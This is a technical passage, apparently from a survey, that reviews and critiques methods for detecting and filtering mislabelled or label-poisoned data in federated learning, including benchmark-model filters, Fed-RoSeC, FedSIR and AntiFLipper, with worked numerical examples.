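A client can avoid some of these failures by keeping all its samples when the filter flags too many. With ideal probabilities and two swapped classes, confident learning flags 40% of the samples whether the noise rate is 40% or 60%, but at 60% the flagged samples are the correctly labelled ones. A client that keeps everything when more than 30% of its samples are flagged would avoid removing them. But it would also keep everything when random errors over ten classes make 60% of its labels wrong and the filter correctly flags them. With two swapped classes and a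 noise rate of 90%, it would still remove the flagged samples, which are the 10% with correct labels. If an attacker has swapped every label in the two classes, the filter flags nothing, just as it would on a client with no errors.

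## Using a trusted reference from outside the client

When an attacker has swapped most of the labels in two classes, the client's dataset fits two opposite rules equally well. Choosing between them takes very little outside information. If one rule is always right and the other always wrong, a single image with a checked label is enough to identify the right one. If the better rule is right on only 90% of images, relying on one checked label leads to the wrong choice 10% of the time, but using the majority of five checked labels does so less than 1% of the time.

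### Learning when most of the data is unsound

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, studied how far this idea extends. They assume that a share α of the data comes from the distribution of interest and nothing about the rest, which an adversary may have chosen. If half the data forms a cloud around one mean and the other half forms an identical cloud around another, no method can determine which cloud comes from the distribution of interest, but a learner can report both means, one of which will be right.

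They define two models for such cases. In list-decodable learning, the learner returns a list of at most m answers, at least one of which must be within a set error of the truth. In semi-verified learning, the learner also receives k verified samples, which are certain to come from the right distribution, and returns a single answer.

A method that returns a list of possible answers can be turned into one that uses verified samples, and vice versa. Choosing from a list of m answers takes a number of verified samples proportional to log m, so a list a thousand times as long needs only a few more. A learner without verified samples can draw random groups of k samples from its untrusted data and treat each group as verified, which produces a list with one answer per group. About (1/α)^k groups are enough for one to be entirely sound, or about 16 groups when α = 0.4 and k = 3.

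One of their main results concerns estimating a mean. If the good data has a variance of at most σ² in every direction, a learner can return a list of roughly 1/α candidate means, one of which is within a constant multiple of

σ · √(log(2/α) / α)

of the true mean. The bound is 2.7 times as large at α = 0.1 as at α = 0.4, but it doesn't grow with the number of dimensions. The reason is that bad data close to the good data can shift the estimate only slightly, while bad data that would shift it a lot has to lie far away, where the learner can recognise it as a separate cluster.

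The result is much weaker for classifiers, the models that federated clients usually train. For a linear classifier, the bound on the extra loss is a constant divided by √α. Charikar and colleagues call this bound "essentially vacuous", because a model that gives both classes a probability of 0.5 has a loss of only 0.69. Their theory explains why a few verified samples can be so valuable, but it doesn't guarantee that a client with mostly flipped labels can train a good classifier.

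Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) later showed in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* that a longer list can include an estimate within any chosen distance ε of the mean of bell-shaped data. The list's length grows exponentially with log²(1/α) / ε², and they proved that no method can do substantially better. The number of trusted samples needed to choose from the list doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. It is proportional to log²(1/α) / ε⁴, so halving the error takes 16 times as many samples.

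### Trusted answers and unreliable crowds

Crowdsourced labelling is closer to the client's problem, because the labels may be wrong but the inputs are sound. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, consider a crowd in which only a minority of workers rate items reliably and the rest may collude. A manager who checks a few items can still select almost all the good ones. The number of checks needed roughly quadruples if the manager halves the share of bad items they will tolerate, but it doesn't grow with the number of items to rate.

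In *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Zeng and Shen (2023) train a classifier on crowdsourced labels, even when 80% of the workers are adversarial. Suppose the other 20% make mistakes at most 1% of the time. We can then expect at most 80.2% of the workers to give the same wrong answer. If a larger share agrees, the answer is almost certainly right. If the majority is smaller, the learner asks a trusted expert and removes the workers who answered wrongly, so adversarial workers must either answer correctly or be removed. How many questions the expert must answer depends on the share of reliable workers, not on the size of the dataset.

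With enough workers, the reliable share can be very small. Meister and Valiant (2017) proved in *A Data Prism* that if each worker rates ten random items and the reliable workers make no mistakes, any reliable share above 1 in 1,024 is enough. If reliable workers get 10% of their ratings wrong, the threshold rises to about 1 in 357. But the number of workers must grow roughly as the number of items to the tenth power, so 100 items would need about 10²⁰ workers.

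These methods need several people to label the same item. A federated client usually has one label for each private sample and no way to send the sample to anyone else. But it can receive a model that someone else trained on samples with checked labels.

### The benchmark-model filter

Tuor and colleagues based their label filter on such a model. The party that wants the global model, which they call the model requester, has a small benchmark dataset whose labels it considers correct. The filter runs once, before federated training starts.

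1. The requester splits the benchmark data into two parts and trains a benchmark model on one of them.
2. It uses this model to compute the loss of each sample in the held-out part. These losses show what is normal for correctly labelled data that the model has not seen.
3. Each client downloads the benchmark model, computes the loss of each of its own samples and sends the list of losses to the server.
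4. The server combines all the clients' losses and compares them with the held-out losses to find a cut-off λ.
5. Each client drops every sample with a loss above λ and trains on the rest.

To choose the cut-off, the server looks for the λ at which the remaining client losses are distributed most like the held-out losses. Let F_V(x) be the share of held-out losses that are at most x. Let F_P(x; λ) be the same share for the client losses, leaving out all those above λ. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two curves:

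G(λ) = max over x of |F_V(x) − F_P(x; λ)|

The server picks the λ with the smallest G. Suppose the held-out losses are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, and the clients' losses are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0.

| Cut-off λ | Client samples kept | Largest gap G |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 4.0 | 8 | 0.50 |

The server chooses a cut-off of 1.0, and the clients drop half their samples. If the clients' losses are distributed like the held-out losses, the best cut-off is near the highest loss and the clients keep almost all their samples, whereas a two-component mixture would still split them into two groups.

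The filter can work even when most of a client's labels are wrong. On the client with 60% swapped labels, a model trained on the client's own data gives correct labels a higher loss than wrong ones. A benchmark model that gives the true digit a probability of 0.9 gives correct labels the lower loss, 0.11 compared with 2.3 for wrong ones.

Tuor and colleagues call noise weak when there are fewer bad samples than good ones, and strong when bad samples can outnumber good ones. All the earlier methods they found for strong noise also needed a small set of clean data, which fits the argument about swapped labels.

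Their most relevant experiment used FEMNIST, a set of about 71,000 handwritten characters in 62 classes, with each writer's images on a separate client. On 75% of the clients, they shifted the label of every sample in 32 of the classes forward by two places, which by their estimate mislabelled 37.5% of the whole dataset. In those classes, about three quarters of the labels across the federation were wrong, and the affected clients had no correct labels. A global model trained on the filtered data was still almost as accurate as one trained on clean data.

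To test strong noise, they made 75% of the training data irrelevant, for example by mixing images of clothing, handwritten digits and everyday objects into a set of house-number photographs. The results were again close to those with clean data. This is an easier test of label checking, because a picture of a shirt looks nothing like a house number.

Filtering improved accuracy by up to 25% over training on everything. The benchmark data was 1% to 5% of the size of the original dataset, and changing its size within that range barely affected accuracy after filtering. For FEMNIST, 1% is about 710 images, or 11 to 12 per class. A model trained only on this few images is much less accurate, but it can still identify many wrong labels. The researchers measured the finished model's accuracy but not the filter's detection rate, so it is unclear how many correctly labelled samples the filter removed.

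The filter still depends on cooperative clients, and a hostile one could also distort the shared cut-off by reporting false losses.

### Fed-RoSeC takes its reference from other clients

A checked benchmark dataset may not exist. *Federated Learning for Robust Malware Detection under Noisy Labels and Malicious Sybils* (Augello, De Paola and Lo Re, 2026) points out that organisations use federated learning for malware detection partly because they have too little reliable, up-to-date data. The paper's method, Fed-RoSeC, looks for honest clients and uses a model trained on those clients' data as the reference.

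The setup has three kinds of clients. Honest clients have correct labels, noisy clients have some wrong labels by accident, and malicious clients label all their malware as harmless and all their harmless apps as malware. One attacker may control many malicious clients under false identities, known as Sybils.

1. All clients take part in a few rounds of training. An extra term in the loss keeps their models close to the global one, so that the server can compare them.
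2. The server measures the distance between every pair of clients, based on how far apart their models are and whether their updates point in similar directions. It sorts the distances into low, medium and high.
3. It groups clients with similar distance patterns into √N clusters, which makes ten clusters for 100 clients. Each cluster's score is its average distance from the clients outside it.
4. It fits a three-component mixture to the scores. The middle group should contain the noisy clients, and a further rule decides which of the outer groups is honest.
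5. The server retrains the global model on the honest clients only.
6. Every other client computes its samples' losses with this model, fits a two-component mixture to them and relabels the samples with the highest losses.
7. Clients whose labels now look clean enough rejoin the training. The server and clients repeat steps 5 to 7 until the labels stop changing.
8. Any clients that still look bad replace all their labels with the global model's predictions, and then everyone trains together.

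Augello and colleagues say that they set the cut-off in step 6 for a false-positive rate of 5%, but their formula puts it at the loss where a sample has a 5% chance of belonging to the low-loss curve, which is usually much stricter. With the two curves from the earlier loss-filter example, a false-positive rate of 5% would put the cut-off at a loss of 0.63. The formula puts it at about 1.01. Only about 0.02% of the low-loss curve lies above that, and the filter would still catch about 95% of the high-loss curve. A strict cut-off makes sense for a filter that relabels samples.

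The Fed-RoSeC experiments used 78,137 Android apps, of which about 53% were malware. The 100 clients trained on apps released before 2016, and the tests used later ones. The table compares Fed-RoSeC with FedCorr in three of the settings.

| Malicious clients | Noisy clients | Honest clients | Wrong labels in all data at the start | After Fed-RoSeC | After FedCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10%, with 90% of labels wrong | 80% | about 20% | below 10% | reduced |
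| 40% | 30%, with 50% of labels wrong | 30% | 55% | below 10% | increased |
| 70% | 10%, with 60% of labels wrong | 20% | 76% | below 10% | increased |

FedCorr relabels samples with a global model that has learned from every client's labels. Once most of those labels are wrong, the model learns the reversed rule and the clients replace their correct labels with wrong ones to match it. Fed-RoSeC avoids this because its reference model learns only from clients that the server has judged honest. At low noise, the two methods produced similarly accurate malware detectors.

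The comparison is somewhat unfair to FedCorr, which was designed for random errors, not for clients that reverse every label. The improvement in label quality is still large, but it depends on two assumptions.

### Can the server tell which group is honest?

When the server detects that two groups of clients disagree, it has to decide which group to trust. Augello and colleagues use the excess kurtosis of the distances between clients, which measures how many distances are extreme. If it is negative, the server trusts the group with the lower scores. Otherwise, it trusts the group with the higher scores. The method assumes that honest clients produce more varied updates than a group of malicious clients that all carry out the same attack.

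This rule can't work on the labels alone. Exchanging the names "malware" and "harmless" on every client in the last row of the table would give the 70 malicious clients correct labels, the 20 honest clients entirely wrong labels, and the other 10 clients 40% wrong labels. The exchange would only reverse the models' outputs, so the distances between clients would stay the same. The server would therefore still pick the same 20 clients as honest, even though all their labels would now be wrong.

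The rule needs some other difference between the groups. If an attacker runs 70 false identities on copies of the same few apps, their updates will be unusually similar. But the attacker could give each identity different apps or flip different labels on each. If the server then chose the wrong group, it would train the reference model on the attacker's data and tell the honest clients to relabel theirs accordingly.

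Augello and colleagues acknowledge that relying on such heuristics is a limitation. They compared the full method with a version that always trusted the higher-scoring group, and that version did clearly worse, especially at high noise. A version that knew which clients were honest did best. These results support the rule for the attacks they simulated, but they don't report how often the rule chose the wrong group, and they didn't test attackers who try to imitate the variety of honest clients.

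### Will malicious clients correct their own labels?

Fed-RoSeC also needs the clients in the other groups, including the malicious ones, to relabel their data. Augello and colleagues assume that malicious clients can alter only their labels, not the parameters they send to the server. But an attacker who reversed the labels on purpose has no reason to correct them at the server's request.

Most of the reported improvement depends on this. In the last row of the table, malicious clients hold 70% of the data. If they ignore the request, at least 70% of all labels stay wrong, however well the noisy clients clean theirs. All clients train together again in the final step, so the malicious ones would contribute most of the average.

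The assumption is much more reasonable if someone else corrupted the labels. An honest client whose data supplier reversed every label would willingly run the correction. Fed-RoSeC is therefore better suited to honest clients with poisoned data than to the Sybil attack in its title. The server would have to exclude a client that refuses to cooperate from the final training.

### Pretrained image models as the reference

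A model pretrained on public data can also serve as a reference if the federation has few clean clients. *Local K-Similarity Constraint for Federated Learning with Label Noise* (Amgain, 2025) uses an image model pretrained without labels. Local training includes an extra term based on which images this model represents similarly, and this limits the influence of wrong labels before the client sends its update. The pretrained model can have a different architecture from the one the clients train. The method improved accuracy on several everyday and medical image benchmarks.

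But a model trained without labels doesn't connect images with class names. In the example with ovals and strokes, it could separate the ovals from the strokes, but it couldn't determine which group should be labelled "0".

Vision-language models such as CLIP can connect a label's name to an image because they learn from images paired with text. *CLIP-guided Federated Learning on Heterogeneous and Long-Tailed Data* (2023) turns the label "cat" into the sentence "This is a cat", then uses CLIP to compare the sentence's features with the image's. A client could flag a photograph labelled "dog" if it matches the sentence for "cat" much better than the sentence for "dog". *Vision-Language Models are Strong Noisy Label Detectors* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes using such models to detect wrong labels.

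The 2023 method doesn't flag any labels. It was designed for uneven data, and it trains each client's model to match both the given labels and CLIP's predictions. Its loss is

cross-entropy with the given label + β · KL(q ‖ p)

where p is the client's prediction, q is CLIP's, and the second term measures how far apart they are. The weight β controls how much CLIP's opinion counts.

The same loss could help a client with mostly wrong labels. Suppose the client has labelled 60% of its cats as dogs, and CLIP gives every cat a probability of 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog. Early in training, when the model treats all cats alike, the loss is lowest if it gives them a probability of

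p(cat) = (0.4 + 0.9β) / (1 + β)

Without CLIP, this is 0.4, so the model predicts "dog". With β = 1 it is 0.65, and any β above 0.25 makes "cat" the more probable class. This calculation leaves out any later memorisation of wrong labels.

### Language models that score their own training data

In instruction tuning, clients train a language model on pairs of instructions and responses. A wrong response is the equivalent of a wrong label, but clients have no fixed list of classes to compare it with. They can instead use the pretrained model to score each pair before training on it.

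*Enhancing Data Quality in Federated Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses a design similar to the benchmark-model filter. Each client scores its samples with the initial global model. The server computes the average score of ten trusted samples, and clients drop everything that scores lower. This cut-off is rather harsh, because about half of all good samples would normally score below the average.

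The choice of score can determine whether filtering helps or hurts. In a test on medical questions with 20 non-IID clients, using the 2023 language model Llama 2, average accuracy on multiple-choice medical tests was 39.6% without filtering. A filter based on perplexity, which measures how unexpected the text is to the model, lowered it to 37.4%. A filter that compared the probability of the answer with and without the question raised it to 44.4%. This is probably because a wrong answer in fluent medical English is not unusual as text but doesn't fit the question.

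Du, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *FedDQC*, use a similar comparison. Their score for a pair is

loss of the response alone − loss of the response given the instruction

If the loss of a response is 80 without the instruction and 50 with it, the score is 30. If the response answers a different question, its loss might fall only from 80 to 78, giving a score of 2. Clients drop low-scoring pairs and train on the rest in stages, starting with the highest scores. Before each stage, they score the remaining pairs again with the latest global model.

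The researchers degraded half of the training data, for example by cutting responses short or swapping them between questions. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, accuracy was 75.0% with only clean data, 68.1% with the mixed data and 75.1% with FedDQC. When FedDQC used the same scores but a random training order, accuracy was 72.5%, so the filter accounts for a little over half of the gain. Scoring took about 1% of the training time.

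These results don't show that the method would work against a consistent attack, because the errors in the bad half of the data were of several kinds and didn't all support the same false answer. If most clients held the same wrong advice about a drug, the updated global model might learn it and give high scores to pairs containing it in later stages. Keeping the original pretrained model as the reference would avoid this, but the reference would then not improve during training.

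### How a reference can fail

A small reference may not include the kind of sample an attacker has targeted. If slanted 0s make up 1% of the data, a trusted set of 100 random samples has a 37% chance of containing none. With 300 samples, the chance falls to 5%. The benchmark-model filter worked with very little data, but it was tested on errors that affected whole classes, and even a small benchmark set has samples from each class.

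A reference can also be biased against unusual clients. Suppose the benchmark data comes from large hospital scanners, and one client uses portable machines. If the benchmark model gives the correct diagnosis on portable scans a probability of only 0.2, the loss is 1.6, and a cut-off of 1.5 removes all of those scans. In Tuor and colleagues' method, a client with no samples below the cut-off drops out of training. The federation then loses the data it needed to train the global model on portable scans.

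The benchmark data for FEMNIST came from only a few writers, yet the filter worked well for the others, so moderate differences in handwriting did no obvious harm. Larger differences can be a problem. *Harnessing Vision-Language Models for Federated Unsupervised Visual Recognition* (2026) found that labels generated by CLIP were unevenly spread over the classes, because CLIP was biased and because clients had different classes. To correct this, clients report how many samples they have assigned to each class, so that the server can set how many they use from each.

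Du and colleagues found a related problem when filtering real conversations between users and chatbots. Two of the filters they compared with their own did slightly worse than training on all the data. One of the two judged samples against a fixed validation set, which they think is a poor standard for such varied data.

References also go out of date. A model trained on last year's malware may classify a new kind as harmless, and a client that relies on it would then relabel its most valuable samples. Asking a person to check the disputed samples would avoid this.

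Wrong labels in the benchmark data are the most dangerous failure, because they affect every client that uses the reference. If the same careless contractor labelled both the benchmark data and the clients' data, the benchmark model may have learned the contractor's errors, and the filter would keep the wrong labels. If the errors are only in the benchmark data, the filter would remove correct labels on every client. The held-out losses wouldn't reveal either problem, because they come from the same benchmark dataset.

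Two people can independently check a benchmark set of a few hundred images, but nobody can check the millions of web images used to train a typical vision-language model this way. A federation could test such a model on the checked images before using it, especially for the classes and kinds of client that matter most. The server can also test the clients' models directly on a checked dataset, as *Federated Learning Client Pruning for Noisy Labels* (2024) does to decide which clients to remove.

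## Detecting a client whose data is mostly poisoned

If most of a client's labels are wrong and nobody has a trusted reference, the server can still decide whether the client should take part in training. It only has to detect that the client's labelled data doesn't fit the other clients' data, without identifying which labels are wrong. Ovi and Gangopadhyay use this check as a second stage, for clients with too many wrong labels for their filter to handle.

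### Comparing classes across clients

The check uses the activations of the network's second-to-last layer, which are the numbers that the final layer turns into class scores. Samples of one class usually have similar activations there.

1. Each client runs all its samples through its local model and records these activations.
2. It reduces each sample's activations to a few numbers, for instance with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data varies most. It sends the server these numbers and the given label of every sample.
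3. For each client, the server groups the samples by label, which gives one cluster per class.
4. The server compares the position of each class's cluster across clients and flags any client whose clusters are far from the others'.
5. It leaves flagged clients out of the average and repeats the check from time to time.

For step 4, Ovi and Gangopadhyay recommend statistical tests alongside visual inspection, but they don't name a test or a threshold.

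This comparison gets easier as a client's labels get worse. Suppose the centres of the real 0s and the real 1s are 10 units apart, and a client with equal numbers of both swaps some of their labels. At a noise rate of 35%, the centre of its samples labelled 0 moves 3.5 units towards the 1s. At 60% it moves 6 units, and at 100% it sits where the other clients have their 1s. Now suppose another client has no real 2s and labels some of its 0s as 2s. Confident learning couldn't clean that client at all, but this comparison makes it easy to spot because its cluster for 2 lies where the other clients have their 0s.

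In the MNIST test, Ovi and Gangopadhyay trained one client with the labels 0 and 1 swapped and another on pictures of vehicles labelled as digits. In a three-dimensional plot, the first client's clusters for 0 and 1 had changed places, while its other clusters were almost exactly where the honest clients' were. All of the second client's clusters were out of place. The plots therefore showed which clients were poisoned and with what type of attack. In a test on city sounds, a swap of the labels "children playing" and "drilling" was just as visible.

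These were easy cases, since the attacks affected entire classes and the researchers knew which clients to look at. They don't report how often the check would flag an honest client. If each client runs its own PCA, the results aren't directly comparable, because PCA doesn't determine which end of an axis is positive. Two honest clients could get mirror images of the same clusters, which can make 0s and 1s appear to change places. The server could avoid this by sending every client the same projection. A local model trained on swapped labels may also learn to give real 0s the activations of 1s, which would hide the swap. This evidently didn't happen on MNIST, but computing the activations with the global model before local training would be safer.

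### What the convergence test shows

In another simulation, 5 of 25 clients had poisoned data, and the global model hadn't converged after 75 rounds. Without those five, it converged in 25 rounds when all clients had a similar mix of classes (IID data) and in 40 rounds when they didn't.

Ovi and Gangopadhyay credit their detection method with this improvement, but according to their graph's caption, the faster runs had only honest clients. Any method that removed exactly the right five clients would have produced the same curves, so the runs show how much correct exclusion can help without testing how reliably the server can choose which clients to exclude.

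### Do reduced activations reveal private data?

Sharing the reduced activations reveals information about the private training data, though Ovi and Gangopadhyay claim it reveals none. The client also sends a label for every sample, so a hospital would be telling the server how many of its patients have each diagnosis. The server has the client's model too, so if it has a particular person's scan and knows the projection, it can compute the scan's reduced activations and look for them in the client's list.

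It is less certain whether the server could reconstruct images it has never seen. Most of the evidence comes from split learning, in which a client runs the first layers of a network and sends the activations to a server that runs the rest. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) describes attacks that recover inputs from these activations, and *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) presents one that uses a generative network. *Guarding the Middle* (2026) shows reconstructions of images that neither the clients nor the attacking network had trained on.

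*DiffusedSplitFed* (2026) considers an observer who trains a reconstruction model on pairs of activations and original medical images. A federated server could produce similar pairs by running public images through its copy of the model.

Such attacks don't always work. *Enabling Federated Inference via Unsupervised Consensus Embedding* (2026) reports poor reconstructions of CIFAR-10 images from shared features, with a structural similarity to the originals below 0.17 (1 means identical). Activations from the second-last layer, reduced to a few numbers, probably contain even less detail, so recognisable reconstructions seem unlikely. Ovi and Gangopadhyay didn't test for them, however.

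A client could reveal much less by sending only the centre and spread of each class's cluster, which is enough to compare positions. It should leave out classes with very few samples, because the centre of a one-sample class is the sample itself.

### FedSIR looks for mixed classes

FedSIR, by Gholami and colleagues, identifies noisy clients from just two numbers per client. Each client first trains the model on its own data for five passes and extracts its samples' features. For each labelled class c, it then computes the main direction of the features, a vector v_c of length 1, by singular value decomposition. The similarity of two classes is

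S(c, d) = |v_c · v_d|

which is 1 if their directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The client sends the server the average similarity over all pairs of classes and the average squared similarity. The server fits a two-component mixture to these values to separate clean clients from noisy ones.

Random errors increase the similarity because each label then covers a mixture of classes, but a complete swap leaves each label covering a single class. In the invented example below, the client has equal numbers of real 0s and real 1s. All real 0s share one feature vector and all real 1s share another, and the similarity between the two vectors is 0.60.

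| Share of labels swapped in both classes | Similarity of the two labelled classes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.78 |
| 40% | 0.97 |
| 60% | 0.97 |
| 80% | 0.78 |
| 100% | 0.60 |

A client that has swapped every 0 and 1 label looks as clean as an honest one, so the server would use its directions as a reference for relabelling other clients' samples. By contrast, Ovi and Gangopadhyay's comparison detects this kind of client most easily. Gholami and colleagues tested only random errors and leave other patterns to future work.

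FedSIR keeps the clients it classifies as noisy in training. These clients relabel their samples using the clean clients' directions and also learn from the global model's predictions. The server multiplies a noisy client's usual weight by e^(−d), where d is the distance between its model and the nearest clean client's model. At d = 0.7, the client counts about half as much as a clean client of the same size.

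Gholami and colleagues simulated ten clients, of which five to seven had between 30% and 90% random errors. The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies. (Their text and their results disagree about which settings had five clean clients. The figures here follow the results.)

| Class mix across clients | Clean clients | Plain averaging, 30% noise | Plain averaging, 50% noise | Plain averaging, 90% noise | Noisy clients excluded | FedSIR, 30% noise | FedSIR, 90% noise |
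|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very uneven | 5 | 73.7% | 71.9% | 68.9% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.9% |
| Uneven | 3 | 83.1% | 80.8% | 40.2% | 78.7% | 84.1% | 83.2% |
| Fairly even | 3 | 84.6% | 82.2% | 40.9% | 82.2% | 85.7% | 84.4% |

FedSIR beat exclusion in every setting, even when 90% of the labels on noisy clients were wrong. In a separate test, relabelling raised accuracy from 80.0% to 84.5% at 90% noise but made little difference at 30% noise.

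### AntiFLipper scores the global model on each client

*AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) uses an even simpler signal, the global model's accuracy on each client's own labels. Every client measures this accuracy at the start of each round, before training, and sends it to the server along with its trained model. A client with mostly wrong labels should report a low accuracy because the global model has learned the right labels from the other clients.

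The server gives each client a trust score and changes it by

± a · (average accuracy − client's accuracy)²

where a sets the speed of adjustment. The score rises if the client's accuracy is at or above the average and falls if it is below. Suppose six honest clients report 0.9 and four attackers report 0.3. The average is 0.66, so each honest client gains 0.058a and each attacker loses 0.130a.

The server rescales the scores after each round and weights the clients' models by them. It leaves a client whose score is below a threshold out of the next average, and excludes the client permanently after a set number of low scores. Requiring repeated low scores protects clients that have only an occasional bad round.

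Rahman and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 100 clients and on CIFAR-10 with 20, making 40% of the clients attackers. In all four settings, the server excluded every attacker and no honest client.

| Dataset | Plain averaging | AntiFLipper | Round by which all attackers were excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 51.9% | 97.1% | 9 |
| MNIST, non-IID | 54.0% | 96.8% | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 47.2% | 70.1% | 15 |
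| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 51.0% | 68.2% | 18 |

Scoring all of a client's data adds only about 11% to the computation for three training passes. Scoring a random tenth adds about 1% and gave similar or better final accuracy. The method also worked against attacks that began halfway through training or occurred only every 15 rounds.

The attackers were easy to recognise, though, because they flipped several classes at once and the global model's accuracy on their MNIST labels soon fell close to zero. If a client with ten equal classes mislabels 60% of one class, the model's accuracy on that client's labels falls by only about six points, which could easily be normal variation between clients. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that partial flips may go unnoticed. Reporting accuracy separately for each class would show a drop of about 60 points in the mislabelled class.

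### The majority assumption returns

The server can identify a client that can't detect its own wrong labels by comparing it with other clients, but only if most of those clients have correct labels. Ovi and Gangopadhyay assume that poisoned clients differ from the majority. If the same contractor swapped two diagnoses at 8 of 15 hospitals, the other 7 would look like the outliers, and the server would exclude the only hospitals with correct labels.

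AntiFLipper can fail in the same way. Rahman and colleagues assume that honest updates dominate the global model. If six of ten clients have swapped every label and the model has learned the swapped labels, it might score 0.9 on their data and 0.1 on the honest clients' data. The honest clients are then below the average of 0.58, so AntiFLipper lowers their trust scores. Rahman and colleagues tested only a 40% share of attackers, so their results don't show the share at which this reversal begins.

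Detection depends on honest clients being the majority among those that have the affected class. If only 5 of 100 clients have images of a rare disease, three attackers among them outnumber the two honest clients, although they make up only 3% of the federation. Poisoned clients can also outnumber honest ones by chance. If each client independently has a 20% chance of being poisoned, there is about a 6% chance that at least three of the five are. Jebreel and colleagues therefore state their limit for ordinary cases as a share of the clients that hold the source class.

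FedSIR worked with seven noisy clients out of ten because random errors mix the classes within each client's own data, and the server can detect this mixing without relying on which labels most clients use. Consistent swapping doesn't mix the classes, so FedSIR's success doesn't show that the majority problem has been solved for that kind of attack. Fed-RoSeC tries to solve it by assuming that honest clients' updates vary more than attackers' updates, but a careful attacker could imitate that variation.

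Some researchers claim that their defences work without an honest majority. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out in *FedLAD* that clustering defences tolerate at most 50% malicious clients. Their method keeps only client models that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. They report that few attacks succeeded when 20% to 80% of clients were malicious.

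It is hard to see why this rule should work. Ten models with many thousands of parameters each are almost certain to be linearly independent, whether the labels they were trained on are right or wrong, so the rule should normally keep all ten. The accuracy claims are also inconsistent. The abstract claims high accuracy with 20% to 50% malicious clients, while the introduction extends this to more than 50%.

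### Clients can misreport

All three checks rely on information that the client computes itself. An attacker could send Ovi and Gangopadhyay's server the correct labels and train on the wrong ones. It could send FedSIR's server low similarities, or claim a good health score for its dataset.

False reports to AntiFLipper can hurt honest clients. If four attackers report an accuracy of 1.0 and six honest clients truthfully report 0.9, the average is 0.94, so the attackers gain trust and the honest clients lose it. Rahman and colleagues say the method depends on a protected reporting path. Encryption alone isn't enough, since a client could encrypt a false number. Trusted hardware could help by proving that the client used the same dataset for the report and for training.

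The server can also examine the update itself, which is harder to falsify because the attack works through it. Jebreel and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 client twice, first with correct labels and then with its cats labelled as dogs. The angle between the two complete updates was only 0.4°, but it was 115° when they compared only the parameters connected to the cat and dog outputs.

The server finds the two classes whose output parameters change most. It divides the clients into two groups by these parameters and drops the group that is smaller, more uniform or both. The defence worked when up to 50% of clients were attackers, and it needs no reports from clients. A server could combine it with AntiFLipper and treat a client as suspect if it reports a normal accuracy but sends an update typical of flipped labels.

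### What it costs to exclude an honest client

An honest client with unusual data can look just like a poisoned one. Rahman and colleagues concede this for clients with very uneven classes, and their non-IID tests used only one moderate level of unevenness. Suppose one client's writers cross their 7s and no other client's writers do. The global model scores badly on this client's 7s, so the client loses trust and the server excludes it. The model then never learns to recognise crossed 7s, so the client's score stays low and the exclusion appears justified.

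In experiments by Gholami and colleagues with uneven classes, training on three clean clients gave 78.7% accuracy, compared with 86.8% when training on all ten clients with correct labels. A server that wrongly excluded the other seven would therefore lose about eight percentage points. There was no such loss in the very uneven setting, where five clients did as well as all ten.

Some defences routinely exclude honest clients. As written, Jebreel and colleagues' procedure for IID and moderately non-IID data always drops one of its two groups of clients, even if there are no attackers. FoolsGold, an older defence that penalises clients with similar updates, reached 3.6% accuracy on non-IID MNIST in Rahman and colleagues' tests, compared with 54.0% for plain averaging.

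In theory, too, keeping every client can be better than excluding some. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that if clients' data differs enough, the error of plain averaging under label poisoning grows no faster than the best achievable rate. A defence that discards unusual updates can therefore do worse than no defence, although poisoned labels can still harm a model trained with plain averaging.

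Excluding a whole client may also be unnecessary. The MNIST client with swapped 0s and 1s still had correct labels for the other eight digits, about 80% of its data. The cluster plots showed which two classes were wrong, so the server could have asked the client to leave out only those.

### When to filter and when to exclude

Ovi and Gangopadhyay switch from filtering a client's data to excluding the client when about 35% of its labels are flipped. The client can't apply this rule using its own filter, which underestimates the noise rate when most labels are swapped. The estimate has to come from outside the client, such as from a model trained on the other clients. Each class should also have its own estimate, because the overall rate can be low even when one class is badly mislabelled.

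The comparison with other clients should come before filtering, because a filter that removes the correct labels can also hide the problem. In the FedSIR example, filtering a client with 60% swapped labels would leave only swapped labels and lower the similarity from 0.97 to 0.60, so the client would look clean.

A workable rule, using 35% as a provisional limit, would be:

1. Before filtering, the client measures how many of its labels in each class disagree with a model trained on other clients.
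2. If fewer than 35% disagree in every class, it runs its label filter and trains on the remaining samples.
3. If more than 35% disagree in a few classes, it leaves those classes out or relabels them with the outside model, and filters the rest.
4. If more than 35% disagree in most classes, or if the client's report doesn't match its update, the server suspends the client and tests it again later with a newer model.
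5. Before the server makes an exclusion permanent, someone at the client checks a few dozen disputed samples by hand. If most of the given labels turn out to be right, the client has unusual data, and the global model needs it.

The limit could be higher for random errors. Gholami and colleagues found that with uneven classes, plain averaging beat exclusion at 50% noise, by 80.8% to 78.7%, and fell behind only at 60%. With very uneven classes, exclusion was already better at 30%. The limit should be lower for consistent flipping, which filters handle less well.

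This rule works only if the outside model is sound, so a federation still needs a trusted reference when most of its clients share the same error. Ovi and Gangopadhyay tested filtering and exclusion separately, so they have no results for a system that switches between the two.
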